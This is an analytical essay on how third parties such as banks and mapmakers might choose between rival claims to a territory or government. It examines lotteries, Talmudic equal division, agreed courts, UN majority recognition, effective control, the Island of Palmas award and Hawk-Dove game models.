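The legal scholar Westen similarly criticises the principle of treating like cases alike. In Westen's view, the principle is empty until some outside value determines which cases are alike, and once people have that value they no longer need the principle. The first claim seems right, but the second goes too far. A bank that has decided to follow effective control could still be tempted to follow recognition when its own government dislikes whoever is in control, and under the principle it should not.

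A fixed rule therefore favours someone in the sense that whoever chose it ranked one ground for authority above the others, so a claimant whose case is stronger on another ground loses.

### Drawing lots

A third party that can't justify naming either claimant could toss a coin. Saunders defends lotteries for goods that can't be divided, when the claims to them are equal, because an equal chance is the next best thing to an equal share. Feys likewise notes that choosing at random restores equal treatment, though only in the chances, since one claimant still gets nothing.

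Saunders thinks the chances need only be equal as far as the parties know. A coin that has already landed will do if nobody has looked at it, and so will a biased coin if nobody knows which way it's biased. People can also agree to a "natural lottery", such as giving a falling object to whoever it lands nearest. Existing possession can't be defended as a natural lottery that B has already won, because B didn't get the territory by chance, and both states know who holds it. Saunders argues that if people suspect a natural lottery is biased, they have a good reason to hold an artificial one.

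Rival claimants should have equal chances only if their claims are equally strong. Saunders distinguishes a fair lottery, in which everyone has the same chance, from a just one, which is a suitable way to settle the particular conflict. Tossing a coin between A and B when their claims are very unequal is fair but not just. If B's claim is groundless, the toss gives B a 50% chance of getting something it has no right to, and takes that chance away from A.

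Lotteries also favour anyone who can recruit extra claimants. If B persuades two friendly factions to enter claims, B's side holds three of the four tickets, and its chance rises from 50% to 75%. The organiser can refuse to admit the factions, but then has to decide which claims are genuine.

Even with a fixed number of claimants, people may be able to manipulate who reaches the final draw. Brandt, Saile and Stricker (2018) discuss an example in *Voting with Ties* that can be applied to two judges. The first judge prefers A and is indifferent between B and C. The second is also indifferent between B and C but ranks A last. Before the draw, the court removes a claimant if at least one judge prefers a rival and no judge prefers the claimant to that rival. If both judges are honest, all three claimants stay in and A has a one in three chance. If the first judge pretends to prefer B to C, the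 court removes C and A's chance rises to one in two.

Sharadin (2016) explains in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* that the philosopher John Broome has proposed weighting the lottery so that each claimant's chance is proportional to the strength of its claim. A claim three times as strong as its rival would have a 75% chance of winning. A groundless claim would have no chance, and factions would gain nothing by splitting if they had to share the original weight. But Kirkpatrick and Eastwood object that the weights are almost impossible to calculate. This objection is especially strong in disputes over authority, because a third party able to establish that A's claim was exactly three times as strong as B's would hardly need a tie-breaking rule.

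Tossing a coin also has a practical problem. If every bank and airline tossed its own coin, about half would deal with A and half with B. They would all need to follow a single public lottery, and the losing state would probably ask for another toss.

### Dividing the thing

If the claimants can share the thing, a third party may not need to pick a winner. In a case in the *Babylonian Talmud*, two people come before a court holding the same garment. If each says that it all belongs to him, they divide its value equally. If one claims all of it and the other claims half, the first receives three quarters and the second one quarter.

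The second result seems odd because splitting the value in proportion to the claims would give two thirds and one third. *Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud* quotes the medieval commentator Rashi's explanation. The person who claims half concedes the other half to his rival, so they are disputing only one half, and each gets half of that.

The method works for other amounts. Let *E* be the value of the thing, and let the claims be *d₁* and *d₂*, which together come to more than *E*. Each claimant first receives whatever the other doesn't claim, and they split the rest equally. The first claimant's share is therefore

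½ × [*E* + max(*E* − *d₂*, 0) − max(*E* − *d₁*, 0)].

| Value | Larger claim | Smaller claim | Larger claimant gets | Smaller claimant gets |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| 100 | 80 | 50 | 65 | 35 |
| 120 | 300 | 90 | 75 | 45 |

In the last row, a claim to 300 counts only as a claim to the whole 120, so exaggeration stops helping once a claim reaches the whole. Below that limit, each extra dollar claimed brings in another 50 cents. Someone who honestly claims half of a disputed garment, against a rival who claims all of it, gets a quarter, but if he claims all of it too, he gets half. If both sides understand this, both will claim everything and the rule will give them half each, whatever they believe they're owed.

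To deter false claims, the Talmudic court made each person swear that he owned at least the share he would receive. According to the translation's notes, someone willing to make a false claim might still be unwilling to commit perjury. The same oath probably wouldn't restrain a foreign ministry, whose officials may sincerely believe that the whole province is theirs.

The court also divided the garment only because both people were holding it. If only one had held it, that person would have had the stronger claim, and the other would have needed evidence. Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Bava Metzia.1.1* includes a note that each must hold a similar length of cloth for the claims to be equal, and that there are no witnesses or other proof. So the court had already used a rule about possession to decide which cases qualified for equal division. B alone holds the disputed territory, so it could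 argue that the garment rule doesn't apply.

Equal division can also be certain to give the wrong answer. The Bank of England could have given each of the two Venezuelan boards control of $975 million in gold, but only one board could properly speak for the central bank that owned it. In the garment dispute, by contrast, half each could be exactly right, because, as the Talmud's discussion points out, both people may have picked up the garment at the same moment.

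When physical division doesn't work, Saunders suggests that people can sometimes take turns, as two drivers might use a parking space on alternate days. Rival governments could in principle occupy an assembly seat in alternate years, but they could hardly govern a city that way, since each would undo the other's laws. Saunders also considers an auction in which the winner compensates the loser. That seems reasonable when two people find a casket on a beach and neither has a right to it, but when the claimants have unequal wealth, it favours the richer one.

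### Agreeing on a rule or a court

The claimants could also choose the rule themselves, which is easier before anyone knows whom it will favour. For example, a bank could specify in its deposit contracts what evidence of authority it would accept if two boards claimed the same account. A government that signed the contract before any dispute would have some reason to choose a sensible test, because the test might later help or hurt it.

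Saunders discusses several philosophers who turn this idea into a test of fairness by asking what people would choose if they didn't know who they were going to be. The answer depends a good deal on what they are assumed to know. The economist John Harsanyi imagined people with an equal chance of becoming anyone. Saunders objects that such people could accept a school's policy of always preferring a white child to an equally qualified black child, since each would have an even chance of being the white one. Real children are already one or the other. In the same way, someone with an equal chance of being A or B might accept the rule "the possessor always wins", but the rule would still work against A once A had lost the territory.

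An imagined choice of this kind can't give a rule neutrality by acceptance, any more than the idealised agreement that Larmore relies on can. Real claimants are also never completely ignorant of how they would fare. A state with a strong army knows that it will probably do well under a rule of effective control, and a state with many allies knows that it will probably do well under a rule of recognition.

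Claimants do sometimes consent after a dispute has begun. Gabon and Equatorial Guinea signed a treaty, known as a special agreement, that referred their dispute over three small islands and their common boundaries to the International Court of Justice. They asked the Court which of the legal titles and treaties they relied on had force between them. In its 2025 judgment in *Gabon/Equatorial Guinea*, the Court found that Equatorial Guinea had succeeded to Spain's title to the islands. Gabon lost on that point, but it had accepted the judges and helped to write the question, so a mapmaker who follows the judgment can cite it to both governments.

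This works less well when one claimant already has what it wants. B governs the territory, so a court could only make its position worse, and B may refuse to appear. Third parties could respond by treating refusal as a forfeit, which would give B a reason to appear. But B would never have accepted that rule, so the rule's supporters would have to defend it on grounds other than consent.

Other claimants want to appear in court but can't. Only states can be parties to cases before the International Court of Justice, so People C couldn't take part in a case between A and B, even if the judges were deciding who should govern C's home. The judgment wouldn't bind C. If a bank then treated the dispute as closed, it would be imposing on C an agreement between C's rivals.

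Where two governments claim the same state, agreement runs into trouble even earlier, because someone has to sign for the state and each government will claim that right. Rivals sometimes avoid this by signing together, but if one refuses, the court can't hear any argument about which of them is the government until it has decided which of them may bring the case.

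## Recognition by a majority of states at the United Nations

If the claimants won't agree on a rule or a judge, a third party could accept the claim of whichever side most members of the United Nations recognise. The UN has 193 members, so 97 make a majority. But people use "recognition at the UN" for four things that often produce different results: recognition by individual states, admission to membership, acceptance of a delegation's credentials, and a General Assembly vote on the dispute.

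### How each procedure works

Recognition in the strict sense is a decision each state makes for itself. No other state can veto it, and no UN body keeps an official count, so anyone who wants a total has to compile one. States don't always make their position clear. According to IANS's *Days after celebrating 5 years of uninterrupted rule in Afghanistan* (2026), Russia is the only state that has formally recognised the Taliban government, but about two dozen maintain diplomatic ties with it. China hosts an accredited Taliban diplomat and keeps an embassy in Kabul without recognising the government. The Taliban's total therefore depends on whether such ties count as recognition.

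UN members decide collectively whether to admit a new member. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council must first recommend the applicant. That takes nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. The General Assembly, in which every member has one vote, must then approve the applicant by two thirds of those voting. Membership shows that the UN treats the applicant as a state, but doesn't settle who governs that state or where its borders run.

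A member state's delegates need credentials, documents naming them as its representatives. A committee of nine states examines these and reports to the Assembly. No state has a veto, though China, Russia and the United States customarily hold three of the nine places. A legal opinion by the Myanmar Accountability Project (2021) sets out the few rules that apply. Rule 27 of the Assembly's rules of procedure requires a head of state, head of government or foreign minister to issue the credentials. In 1970 the UN's Legal Counsel described the examination of credentials as a "procedural matter".

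Checking the signature on a delegation's credentials works as long as everyone knows who the foreign minister is. When two governments claim the same state, each names its own foreign minister, and checking signatures can't settle which government to recognize. For such cases the Assembly adopted resolution 396(V) in 1950, under which members should consider the Charter's purposes and principles and the circumstances of each case. Members can therefore consider almost anything, so the resolution does little to settle which claim should prevail.

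The UN Credentials Committee doesn't apply rule 27 strictly even to undisputed delegations. Its *Report of the Credentials Committee* (2024) lists 84 members that had submitted formal credentials and another 106 that had sent only copies, or letters from their missions in New York. The committee accepted both groups on the understanding that the originals would follow. For Myanmar and Afghanistan, it had two letters each naming different people, one from the country's foreign ministry and one from its envoy in New York, and it postponed both decisions.

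Finally, the Assembly can vote on a dispute directly. No member has a veto, and abstentions don't count as votes. Most resolutions need a simple majority, but important questions need two thirds. Resolutions about territory are recommendations, so even a large majority doesn't oblige the other members to agree.

The choice of threshold can decide who wins. In 1970 the Assembly voted 51 to 49 to give China's seat to the government in Beijing, which ruled the mainland, instead of the one in Taipei. But the members had classed this as an important question, which required a two-thirds majority, so Taipei kept the seat. A year later Beijing won by 76 to 35, which met both thresholds.

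### Crimea and Palestine

In March 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea following a referendum there, the UN General Assembly called on states not to recognise any change in Crimea's status. Its resolution, *Territorial integrity of Ukraine* (2014), passed by 100 votes to 11. The foreign ministry of Lithuania, one of the sponsors, noted that a resolution declaring the referendum invalid had gone first to the Security Council, where Russia vetoed it. Russia, one of the claimants, could therefore block the decision in the Council but had only one of 193 votes in the Assembly.

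The table compares this vote with four others. "Not voting" covers members that were absent or didn't take part.

| Subject of the vote | Date | For | Against | Abstaining | Not voting |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Observer state status for Palestine | November 2012 | 138 | 9 | 41 | 5 |
| Crimea | March 2014 | 100 | 11 | 58 | 24 |
| Russia's annexation of four more Ukrainian regions | October 2022 | 143 | 5 | 35 | 10 |
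| Palestine's participation in the 2025 session | September 2025 | 145 | 5 | 6 | 37 |
| Palestine's participation in the 2026 session | September 2026 | 152 | 3 | 4 | 34 |

The Crimea resolution had the support of 90% of the members that voted for or against it, but only 52% of the whole membership. If four supporters had stayed away, it would still have passed by 96 to 11, but a bank that required a majority of all UN members would not have known whose claim to accept. The abstentions are also hard to interpret. A state might abstain because it doubts Ukraine's title, or because it accepts that title but doesn't want to quarrel with Russia.

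Ukraine won 43 more votes in the 2022 vote on the four regions than in the earlier vote on Crimea. Both claims rested on the same internationally recognised borders, so the increase probably had more to do with how governments had come to see Russia than with the strength of Ukraine's title.

Palestine has won large majorities but still isn't a UN member. The 2012 vote made it a non-member observer state, which can speak in the Assembly but not vote on resolutions. In July 2026 its UN envoy said that 160 states recognised it, according to El Watan News' *مندوب فلسطين بالأمم المتحدة* (2026). That is the claimant's own count, but it would still be a majority if it were 50 too high. India still backed Palestine's application for full membership that month, according to Times of Oman's *India backs Palestine's UN membership bid* (2026). When the Security Council voted on the application in April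 2024, twelve of its fifteen members were in favour, but the United States vetoed it.

The Assembly has since voted on Palestine's participation session by session. *152 countries reject US decision to bar Palestinian delegation* (2026), from the Palestinian state news agency WAFA, presents the latest vote as a reply to the American decision to keep the delegation out. As the UN's host, the United States can refuse delegates entry to New York, so it has some power over who attends even where it has no veto. A mapmaker will show a State of Palestine if they follow recognitions or Assembly votes, but not if they follow the list of UN members.

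### The seats of Afghanistan and Myanmar

Afghanistan's case is almost the reverse. Nobody disputes its 80-year membership, but the Taliban have governed the country since August 2021 without getting its UN seat. In November 2026 they were still asking the UN to give the seat to their nominee, according to Ariana News' *Afghanistan marks 80 years of UN membership amid ongoing dispute over representation* (2026). The envoy in New York, Nasir Ahmad Faiq, represents the republic the Taliban overthrew.

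Faiq's position is weak. Rahmati (2026) reported in *Afghanistan Absent From UN General Assembly Podium for Sixth Consecutive Year* that Faiq did not address the Assembly in September. Members that fall two years behind with their contributions keep their seats but lose their vote unless the Assembly excuses them. In the session that began in 2025, the Assembly excused Bolivia and Sao Tome and Principe, but a United Nations press release records a complaint that it had not excused Afghanistan.

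Myanmar's ambassador, Kyaw Moe Tun, has made much more use of the seat. He represents the National Unity Government, which opposes the military. Mizzima's *UN General Assembly keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun as Myanmar’s UN representative* (2025) reproduces a text in which that government counted 76 statements at UN meetings during the 2024 session.

The ambassadors for Afghanistan and Myanmar remain in their seats because the General Assembly has repeatedly deferred deciding between rival claims, not because a majority voted for them. The Assembly deferred both decisions in December 2021 (UN News, *General Assembly defers decision on Afghanistan and Myanmar seats*). It did so again in 2022, when it also deferred a decision on rival claims to Libya's seat (Cyprus Mail, 2022). It postponed the Afghanistan and Myanmar decisions again in 2024. The UN Credentials Committee's *Report of the Credentials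 Committee* (2025) again concerned both countries, and on 12 December 2025 the Assembly approved it by consensus, including the deferral on Myanmar.

On 2 December 2026 the committee again deferred its decision on Myanmar, according to DVB's *Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun retains Myanmar’s seat at the United Nations* (2026). Radio Free Asia's Burmese service (2026) noted that the committee's nine members included China and Russia, which back the military's government. The other seven were the United States, Belgium, the Bahamas, Benin, Jamaica, Uganda and Vanuatu.

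The committee postponed its decision on who should hold Myanmar's seat, an outcome that states with opposite views of the military could all accept. Calling this a "principled decision" and a public rejection of Myanmar's military leader, as 191 civil society organisations did in a statement published by Burma Campaign UK, overstates it. The postponement did have a practical effect, as its supporters said, because the ambassador they backed kept the seat for another year.

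A bank that treats the UN's choice of delegation as majority recognition would be making a similar mistake. Nobody has counted how many members prefer Kyaw Moe Tun, and he might win or lose a vote. The deferrals favour whoever already holds the seat, which in both countries is not the claimant that controls the capital.

### Why a third party might still follow the majority

One advantage of the rule, at least in the form of an Assembly vote, is that the result is public. A software company can look up how every member voted on Crimea instead of hiring experts on Crimean history. Anyone who suspects the company of bias can check whether it also followed the majority in other disputes.

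Another advantage is that a claimant can't produce a majority by itself. An army can seize a city or issue documents from a ministry it occupies, but neither wins it votes at the United Nations. AsiaOne's *Myanmar government revokes status and seeks action against UN envoy* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Myanmar's military-backed government announced it had revoked the status of Kyaw Moe Tun, the country's UN ambassador. Less than three months later he still held the seat. This protection is weaker on questions of membership, because a permanent member of the Security Council can use its veto to support its own claim or an ally's.

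The rule also has neutrality of treatment, because it would have selected Russia if 100 states had supported Russia and 11 had supported Ukraine. Third parties that follow the same majority will at least treat the same claimant as entitled, which they wouldn't if each judged the history for itself or tossed its own coin.

When two member states in a dispute signed the Charter, they agreed that the Assembly could discuss disputes and make recommendations, but not that a bank could treat a recommendation as a judgment about title. A people without a state hasn't signed anything. The Charter therefore provides much less neutrality by acceptance than a special agreement to go to court does.

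### Voters with interests

The obvious objection is that the voters are governments with allies, trading partners and borders of their own. A court would remove a judge who had sold weapons to one of the parties, but a government that has done so can still vote in the General Assembly, as can the parties themselves.

A defender of the rule can reply that a self-interested reason can still be impartial between the parties, as in Patten's example of Denmark and Norway. Lithuania's foreign minister said the vote on Crimea sent a message that changing borders by force was unacceptable. A small state has an obvious interest in that principle, whichever claimant benefits, and the same interest would lead it to vote against Ukraine if Ukraine had seized part of Russia.

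A vote doesn't show why a state cast it. Lithuania is also a friend of Ukraine, and either motive would have produced the same vote. Some of these friendships may cancel out among 193 voters, but states often vote in blocs, and one powerful ally can bring many others along. A claimant can also offer aid or trade in return for recognition. So a majority of states is weaker evidence about title than the same majority of independent judges would be.

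Bias among the voting states matters less if the third party doesn't treat the majority as evidence of which claim is right. A bank may only want a public answer that other banks will share, and a biased vote can provide one. The bank should then say that it follows the majority to be consistent with other banks, which is easier to defend than saying the majority is probably right.

### One state, one vote

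On the 2024 Credentials Committee, Monaco, with fewer than 40,000 people, and China, with 1.4 billion, had one vote each. China and India together have more than a third of the world's population, but when they abstained on Crimea, they counted as two of the 58 abstentions. The 97 smallest members could form a majority of the UN while representing fewer than one in twenty people.

Defenders reply that the UN is an organisation of states, and that equal votes prevent a few large states from settling small states' disputes for them. Any other weighting would also need a defence. Weighting votes by population would let China and India outvote most of the world, and weighting them by contributions to the UN budget would favour rich countries.

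This is a good defence of the Assembly's voting system for the Assembly's purposes. It is a weaker defence of a mapmaker who describes the result as "world opinion", because the equal votes belong to governments. Politics can also affect how many governments have a vote. From 1945 the Soviet Union in effect had three votes, because Ukraine and Belarus had their own seats while they were Soviet republics. This resembles the problem of extra claimants in a lottery.

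### Judging those who want to leave

The most serious objection is that the rule may be biased against peoples who want a state of their own. They have no vote, and the states that judge them often have separatist movements too. A government that fears losing a province has a reason to oppose secession everywhere, whatever the merits of a particular claim. If the voting states share this interest, their biases won't cancel out, however many of them vote.

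However, many UN members have good reason to sympathise with a people seeking independence, because most of those that joined after the original 51 had once been colonies or parts of larger states. The votes on Palestine also show that existing states will support a new one by large majorities.

A new state can join the UN much more easily when the state it left consents. South Sudan joined within days of becoming independent in 2011, after Sudan had accepted the result of its independence referendum. If the old state objects and has an ally with a Security Council veto, recognition by most states may not be enough. The majority rule can be impartial between two members that both have votes and diplomats, and still be biased against a claimant that has neither. Applying the same test to everyone doesn't remove that bias, just as a tribunal that requires original documents from every claimant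 disadvantages one whose archive has burned down.

### The invented dispute

In the dispute between State A, State B and People C, 110 members recognise A's title, 15 recognise B's and 68 take no position. A wins, recognised by 57% of all members and 88% of those that have taken a position.

B might object that the silent states have accepted the new situation, perhaps by continuing to trade with the territory and not protesting for twelve years. If all 68 count as accepting the possessor, B has 83 states instead of 15. A still wins by 110 to 83, but it no longer has two thirds of the states counted. A bank that required a two-thirds majority before it stopped dealing with the possessor would therefore keep dealing with B.

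This way of counting also makes A's position fragile. Suppose 14 of A's supporters withdraw their recognition and don't recognise anyone else. A still leads by 96 to 15 if silent states are left out of the count, though it is one short of a majority of the membership. But if silence counts as acceptance of the possessor, B wins by 97 to 96, even though no more states have recognised it.

A could argue the opposite. The silent states may have dealt with A as the territory's government for decades and never said that they had changed their minds. If silence means keeping one's last stated position, all 68 might count for A, which would then win by 178 to 15. Choosing between the two readings means choosing a baseline, and the number of silent states can't settle that choice.

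The states can also be weighted by population. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the states recognising A have a total of 2.4 billion people, those recognising B have 3.2 billion because two of them are very populous, and the silent states have 2.6 billion.

| Method of counting | A | B | Silent | Who is ahead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| One vote per state | 110 | 15 | 68 | A |
| One vote per state, silence accepts the possessor | 110 | 83 | 0 | A |
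| By population, in billions | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.6 | B |
| By population, silence accepts the possessor | 2.4 | 5.8 | 0 | B |

B is now ahead, although no government has changed its mind. With 39% of the total, B has a majority only if the silent states are counted as supporting it. These are still the views of governments, weighted by population, and most of the people they govern have probably never heard of the territory.

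People C has no recognitions, so it gets zero in every row. It could improve its position only by persuading states to recognise it, but it has no embassies through which to persuade them and no vote to offer in return.

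## Effective control

A claimant that 110 states recognise may govern nothing, while its unrecognised rival collects the taxes. A third party that follows the rule of effective control sides with the rival. Banks and foreign ministries find the rule attractive because they often have to deal with whoever governs anyway. A lawyer who needs a deed from a provincial land registry, for example, has to get it from whoever runs the registry.

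### Who governs, how firmly and for how long

In most countries, such as Portugal, who has effective control is a plain question of fact. The test is harder to apply when several groups govern parts of the same country. Suppose rebels hold 70% of the land, but the old government holds the capital, the seaports and 60% of the people. Either could claim to control the country, and a third party has to decide whether land, people or ministries matter most. According to *Introduction to the AJIL Unbound Symposium on Recognition of Governments*, the legal scholar Vidmar argues that when neither side has exclusive control, states may take human rights into account. On that view, states can judge the rivals partly on merit when the facts of control don't settle who governs.

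Control must also be the claimant's own. *Identifying Governments in International Law* (Pavlopoulos, 2025) notes that this requirement excludes puppet governments, such as the one Iraq set up in Kuwait in 1990. William Howard Taft, the US chief justice, applied a similar standard of "independence and control" in 1923, when he arbitrated a dispute between Britain and Costa Rica. But many governments rely on foreign troops or money, and their opponents usually call them puppets, so a third party has to decide how much dependence disqualifies a claimant.

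A test of effective control also has to specify how long control must last, since soldiers who seize the ministries may be in prison within days. In July 2011, a group of states recognised Libya's National Transitional Council while Gaddafi's forces were still fighting it (Hasar 2025, *Recognition of Governments and the Prohibition of Intervention*). A third party that required a year of stable government would have kept dealing with Gaddafi for longer.

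### The Island of Palmas

The best-known decision in favour of effective control is the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Island of Palmas Case (or Miangas)* (1928), which concerned a small, isolated island between the Philippines and the Netherlands East Indies. An American general's visit in 1906 revealed that both the United States and the Netherlands considered the island theirs. They eventually agreed to let the Swiss lawyer Max Huber decide.

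The United States claimed the island through Spain, which had ceded the Philippines to it in 1898 and whose explorers had probably seen the island in the sixteenth century. The Netherlands based its claim on having governed the island through agreements with local princes since 1677. Huber was willing to suppose that seeing the island had once been enough to give Spain sovereignty. But he held that a right created under the law of its time lasts only if its holder keeps meeting the requirements of later law. By the nineteenth century states required occupation to be effective, and the United States couldn't show that Spain had ever governed the island. Huber held that the continuous and peaceful display of sovereignty is "as good as a title".

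Huber's reasons had a lot to do with third parties. A state that excludes other states from a territory has a duty to protect their rights and their citizens there, and it can't do that without governing the territory. National courts can protect landowners who never visit their land, but no authority above the states could do the same for an absent sovereign. These reasons don't depend on the Dutch being in the right, so his rule has a good claim to neutrality of justification.

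The Dutch had done little to govern the island. A Dutch official who visited in 1895 thought he was the first to do so, and the islanders told him no European had come before. The better evidence included a list of 88 taxpayers, who owed one florin each, and a coat of arms the Dutch gave the local headman in 1896. Huber thought one couldn't expect frequent acts of government on a small and distant island. He added that he would have reached the same result even if this evidence had been insufficient. The two governments had asked him to decide between them, and in case of doubt he would have preferred the existing arrangement, which already gave the inhabitants and other states some protection.

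The award is less helpful to conquerors than it may seem. Huber found no record of anyone protesting against Dutch rule between 1666 and 1906, and he required that a rival should have had a reasonable chance to discover what was going on. He also ignored everything that happened after the dispute began, so neither state could strengthen its case by sending more officials. A state that seizes a province and receives a protest every year has control, but it doesn't have the long, peaceful display that won the Dutch their island. (Nobody seems to have asked the 88 taxpayers which country they preferred.)

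### Declining to judge governments

Huber had to choose between rival claims, but in September 1930 Mexico's foreign minister, Genaro Estrada, announced that his country would no longer do so. According to Jessup's *The Estrada Doctrine* (1931), Mexico would stop making statements about recognising governments that came to power through coups or revolutions, and would simply keep or withdraw its diplomats as it saw fit. Estrada called recognition an "insulting practice" because it meant judging other countries' internal affairs. Encyclopedia.com's *Estrada Doctrine* connects this view with Mexico's own trouble in getting the United States and other powers to recognise its revolutionary governments.

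Estrada had a point. Jessup thought that revolutionary governments around the Caribbean had little chance of surviving without American recognition. If every state followed Mexico, the survival of a small country's revolutionary government would depend less on a large country's opinion of it.

The doctrine works well once a revolution has succeeded. Mexico keeps its embassy open and makes no statement about the new government. While the fighting continues, however, the ambassador still has to decide whom to deal with. Jessup asked whether diplomats should deal with the officials in the capital if revolutionaries held the rest of the country, and who should receive a payment that fell due to the state in the meantime. He concluded that the doctrine would not always spare foreign governments from choosing between rivals.

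When Mexico says nothing, it usually ends up accepting whoever has effective control. Diplomats who stay on under the new rulers have accepted them for most practical purposes. Jessup also observed that the doctrine seems to erase the distinction between winning power in an election and taking it in a coup. People who think that distinction matters won't regard Mexico's silence as neutral, although Mexico can fairly reply that it treats every new government the same way.

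States that refuse to recognise a government can end up in much the same position. By November 2026, China, the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan had accepted ambassadors from the Taliban without recognising their government, according to Prokerala's *Taliban admin yet to gain global recognition, except from Russia* (2026). The three states presumably wanted to deal with whoever governs Afghanistan.

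### Hume's argument from bloodshed

Estrada's reason was respect for other states. Hume had offered a more general defence of accepting whoever is in power, and it can be set out in four steps:

1. People need a government, and so they need to know whom to obey.
2. Where no older title survives, nobody has a better right to rule than the possessor.
3. Replacing a government leads to bloodshed and confusion.
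4. So, where no older title survives, people should accept the possessor's right to rule.

Hume supports this with the example of the Roman emperors. The legions chose them, and election by the senate was a formality. Hume argues that if force could never give an emperor a right to rule, then the known world had no government for centuries and nobody owed obedience to anyone, which he thinks is absurd.

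Romans could have had good reasons to obey an emperor, such as avoiding another civil war, even if he had no right to the position. Similarly, drivers should usually follow a passer-by who is directing traffic where the lights have failed, even though the passer-by has no official authority. Hume's argument gives subjects a reason to obey whoever holds power, but it doesn't by itself show that outsiders should treat that person as entitled to the country's gold.

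The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Hume noticed that a similar argument would allow a thief to keep a stolen horse, and he rejected it for private property because it would prevent restitution and encourage violence. He admitted that the same objections seem to apply to governments. But he thought the interest in peace outweighs them there, because changes of government always bring bloodshed, whereas private property can change hands without it.

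Removing a ruler who holds power often causes bloodshed, but not always. Yahya Jammeh lost The Gambia's presidential election in 2016 and refused to leave, but he went into exile without a war in January 2017, after neighbouring states sent troops. Third parties such as banks, unlike subjects, can also refuse a usurper's signature without starting a rebellion, and a bank that accepts it may be funding the usurper's ammunition. An outsider who wants to avoid bloodshed may therefore have reason to reject the claim of whoever is in control.

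The second premise limits the argument further, because a state that has just lost a province usually has an older title to it, and Hume thought present possession alone can't defeat such a title.

### Why possession settles disputes without merit

Possession often ends a dispute even when nobody thinks the possessor deserves to win. Biologists explain this with a simple model, the Hawk-Dove game. Two animals meet over a territory worth 4. A "hawk" fights for it, while a "dove" makes threats but retreats if the other fights. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 4 or suffering an injury that costs 6, so each averages −1. Two doves have an even chance of getting the territory, so each averages 2. The table shows what an animal gets on average:

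| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---:|---:|
| Playing hawk | −1 | 4 |
| Playing dove | 0 | 2 |

Suppose first that the animals can't tell who owns the territory. When all the others play the same strategy, an animal does better playing the opposite one, so the population settles at a mix where hawks and doves do equally well. With a prize of 4 and a loss of 6 from injury, the proportion of hawks, *p*, satisfies −*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 2(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 2/3, the prize divided by the loss. Each animal then gains about 0.67 per meeting on average, and four meetings in nine end in a fight. *Evolutionary Game Theory* gives an example with a prize of 2 and a loss of 10, in which 20% are hawks.

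If the animals all follow the rule "owner keeps", playing hawk when they own the territory and dove when they intrude, the owner gets 4 and the intruder gets nothing. An animal that finds itself in each role half the time averages 2, three times as much as before, because nobody fights. No animal gains by breaking the rule, since an intruder that fights averages −1 instead of 0, and an owner that plays dove averages 2 instead of 4.

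But "intruder wins" works just as well. If owners always retreat and intruders always take over, nobody fights and the average is again 2. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell note in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior* (2006) that in the basic model this rule is stable exactly when "owner keeps" is. Animals could equally well settle it by which of them is facing the sun. *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (2011) mentions a social spider that the biologist John Maynard Smith gave as an example of owners giving way. So the usefulness of "owner keeps" doesn't show that the owner deserves to win, since an equally good argument would support the intruder.

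In a more realistic model, Kokko and colleagues let the amount of fighting affect how many animals die and how many territories fall vacant. "Intruder wins" can still be stable, but a population that starts out fighting over everything is most likely to end up with complete or partial respect for owners. Maynard Smith had suggested that if intruders always won, animals would keep moving and have no time to breed. Similarly, a country that changed rulers whenever someone new reached the palace would struggle to run a school system. This is a good reason to prefer "owner keeps" to "intruder wins", but it only supports having some stable rule about possession. State A could still say that it was the owner until B intruded.

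The model also helps to explain why some losers never accept the result. The average of 2 combines 4 for owners and nothing for intruders, a gap that matters less to animals that regularly change roles than to a state that has permanently lost a province. Kokko and colleagues find that universal fighting can be stable when animals without a territory die young and rarely find a new one. Displaced people who can't settle elsewhere may be in a similar position. "Owner keeps" also depends on the injury outweighing the prize. If the territory is worth 10 instead of 4, two hawks average 2 each, and the intruder does better by fighting than by retreating.

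### Paying people to use force

If third parties always accept whoever is in control, they make taking control more valuable. Suppose an attempt to seize a province costs 6, whether or not it succeeds, and the province is worth 10. The attempt is profitable on average if the chance of success is above 6/10, or 60%. Now suppose banks and foreign governments will treat a successful attacker as entitled to govern the province, so the attacker can borrow against it and sell its minerals abroad. If that adds 5 to the province's value, the attempt is profitable on average if the chance of success is above 6/15, or 40%. An attacker with an even chance of success would invade only in the second case.

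These numbers are invented, but governments do behave as if formal acceptance had value beyond control. In November 2026 Ukraine rejected an American proposal to redraw the borders of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions so that Russia could claim to have captured both completely, although refusing would not by itself remove any Russian soldiers. Meduza's *Ukraine rejects U.S. proposal to redraw Donetsk and Luhansk borders* (2026) cites a Ukrainian source who said the country would never recognise Russia's occupation, even de facto.

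Third parties could reduce the reward by waiting. Suppose they accept an attacker only after ten years, and a successful attacker has an even chance of lasting that long. Acceptance then adds 2.5 on average instead of 5, and the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 6/12.5, or 48%. But the bank still needs another rule for the first ten years.

A defender of effective control could reply that the rule also shortens wars, because a defeated government has less reason to keep fighting if nobody will still recognize its claim to rule. That may be right, in which case the rule would cause more seizures of power but shorter wars, and it's hard to say in general which effect is larger.

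Roth (2011), in *Secessions, Coups and the International Rule of Law*, defends effective control on different grounds. He finds it "unappealing at its core" because it means respecting the results of "trials by ordeal", but the alternatives are also disputed. Both sides in a civil war usually claim to speak for the people, and majority rule leaves open which people to count. Roth thinks states can still agree that some outcomes plainly violate self-determination and refuse to accept them, although the alternatives they support tend to be improvised.

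### The duty not to recognise

To reduce the reward for force, international law requires states not to recognise certain unlawful situations, including the acquisition of territory by force. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) explained what such a duty involves in a case about Namibia, *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971). South Africa had governed Namibia under an international mandate. The UN General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966, but South Africa stayed, and in 1970 the Security Council declared its presence illegal. The ICJ held by 13 votes to 2 that South Africa had to leave.

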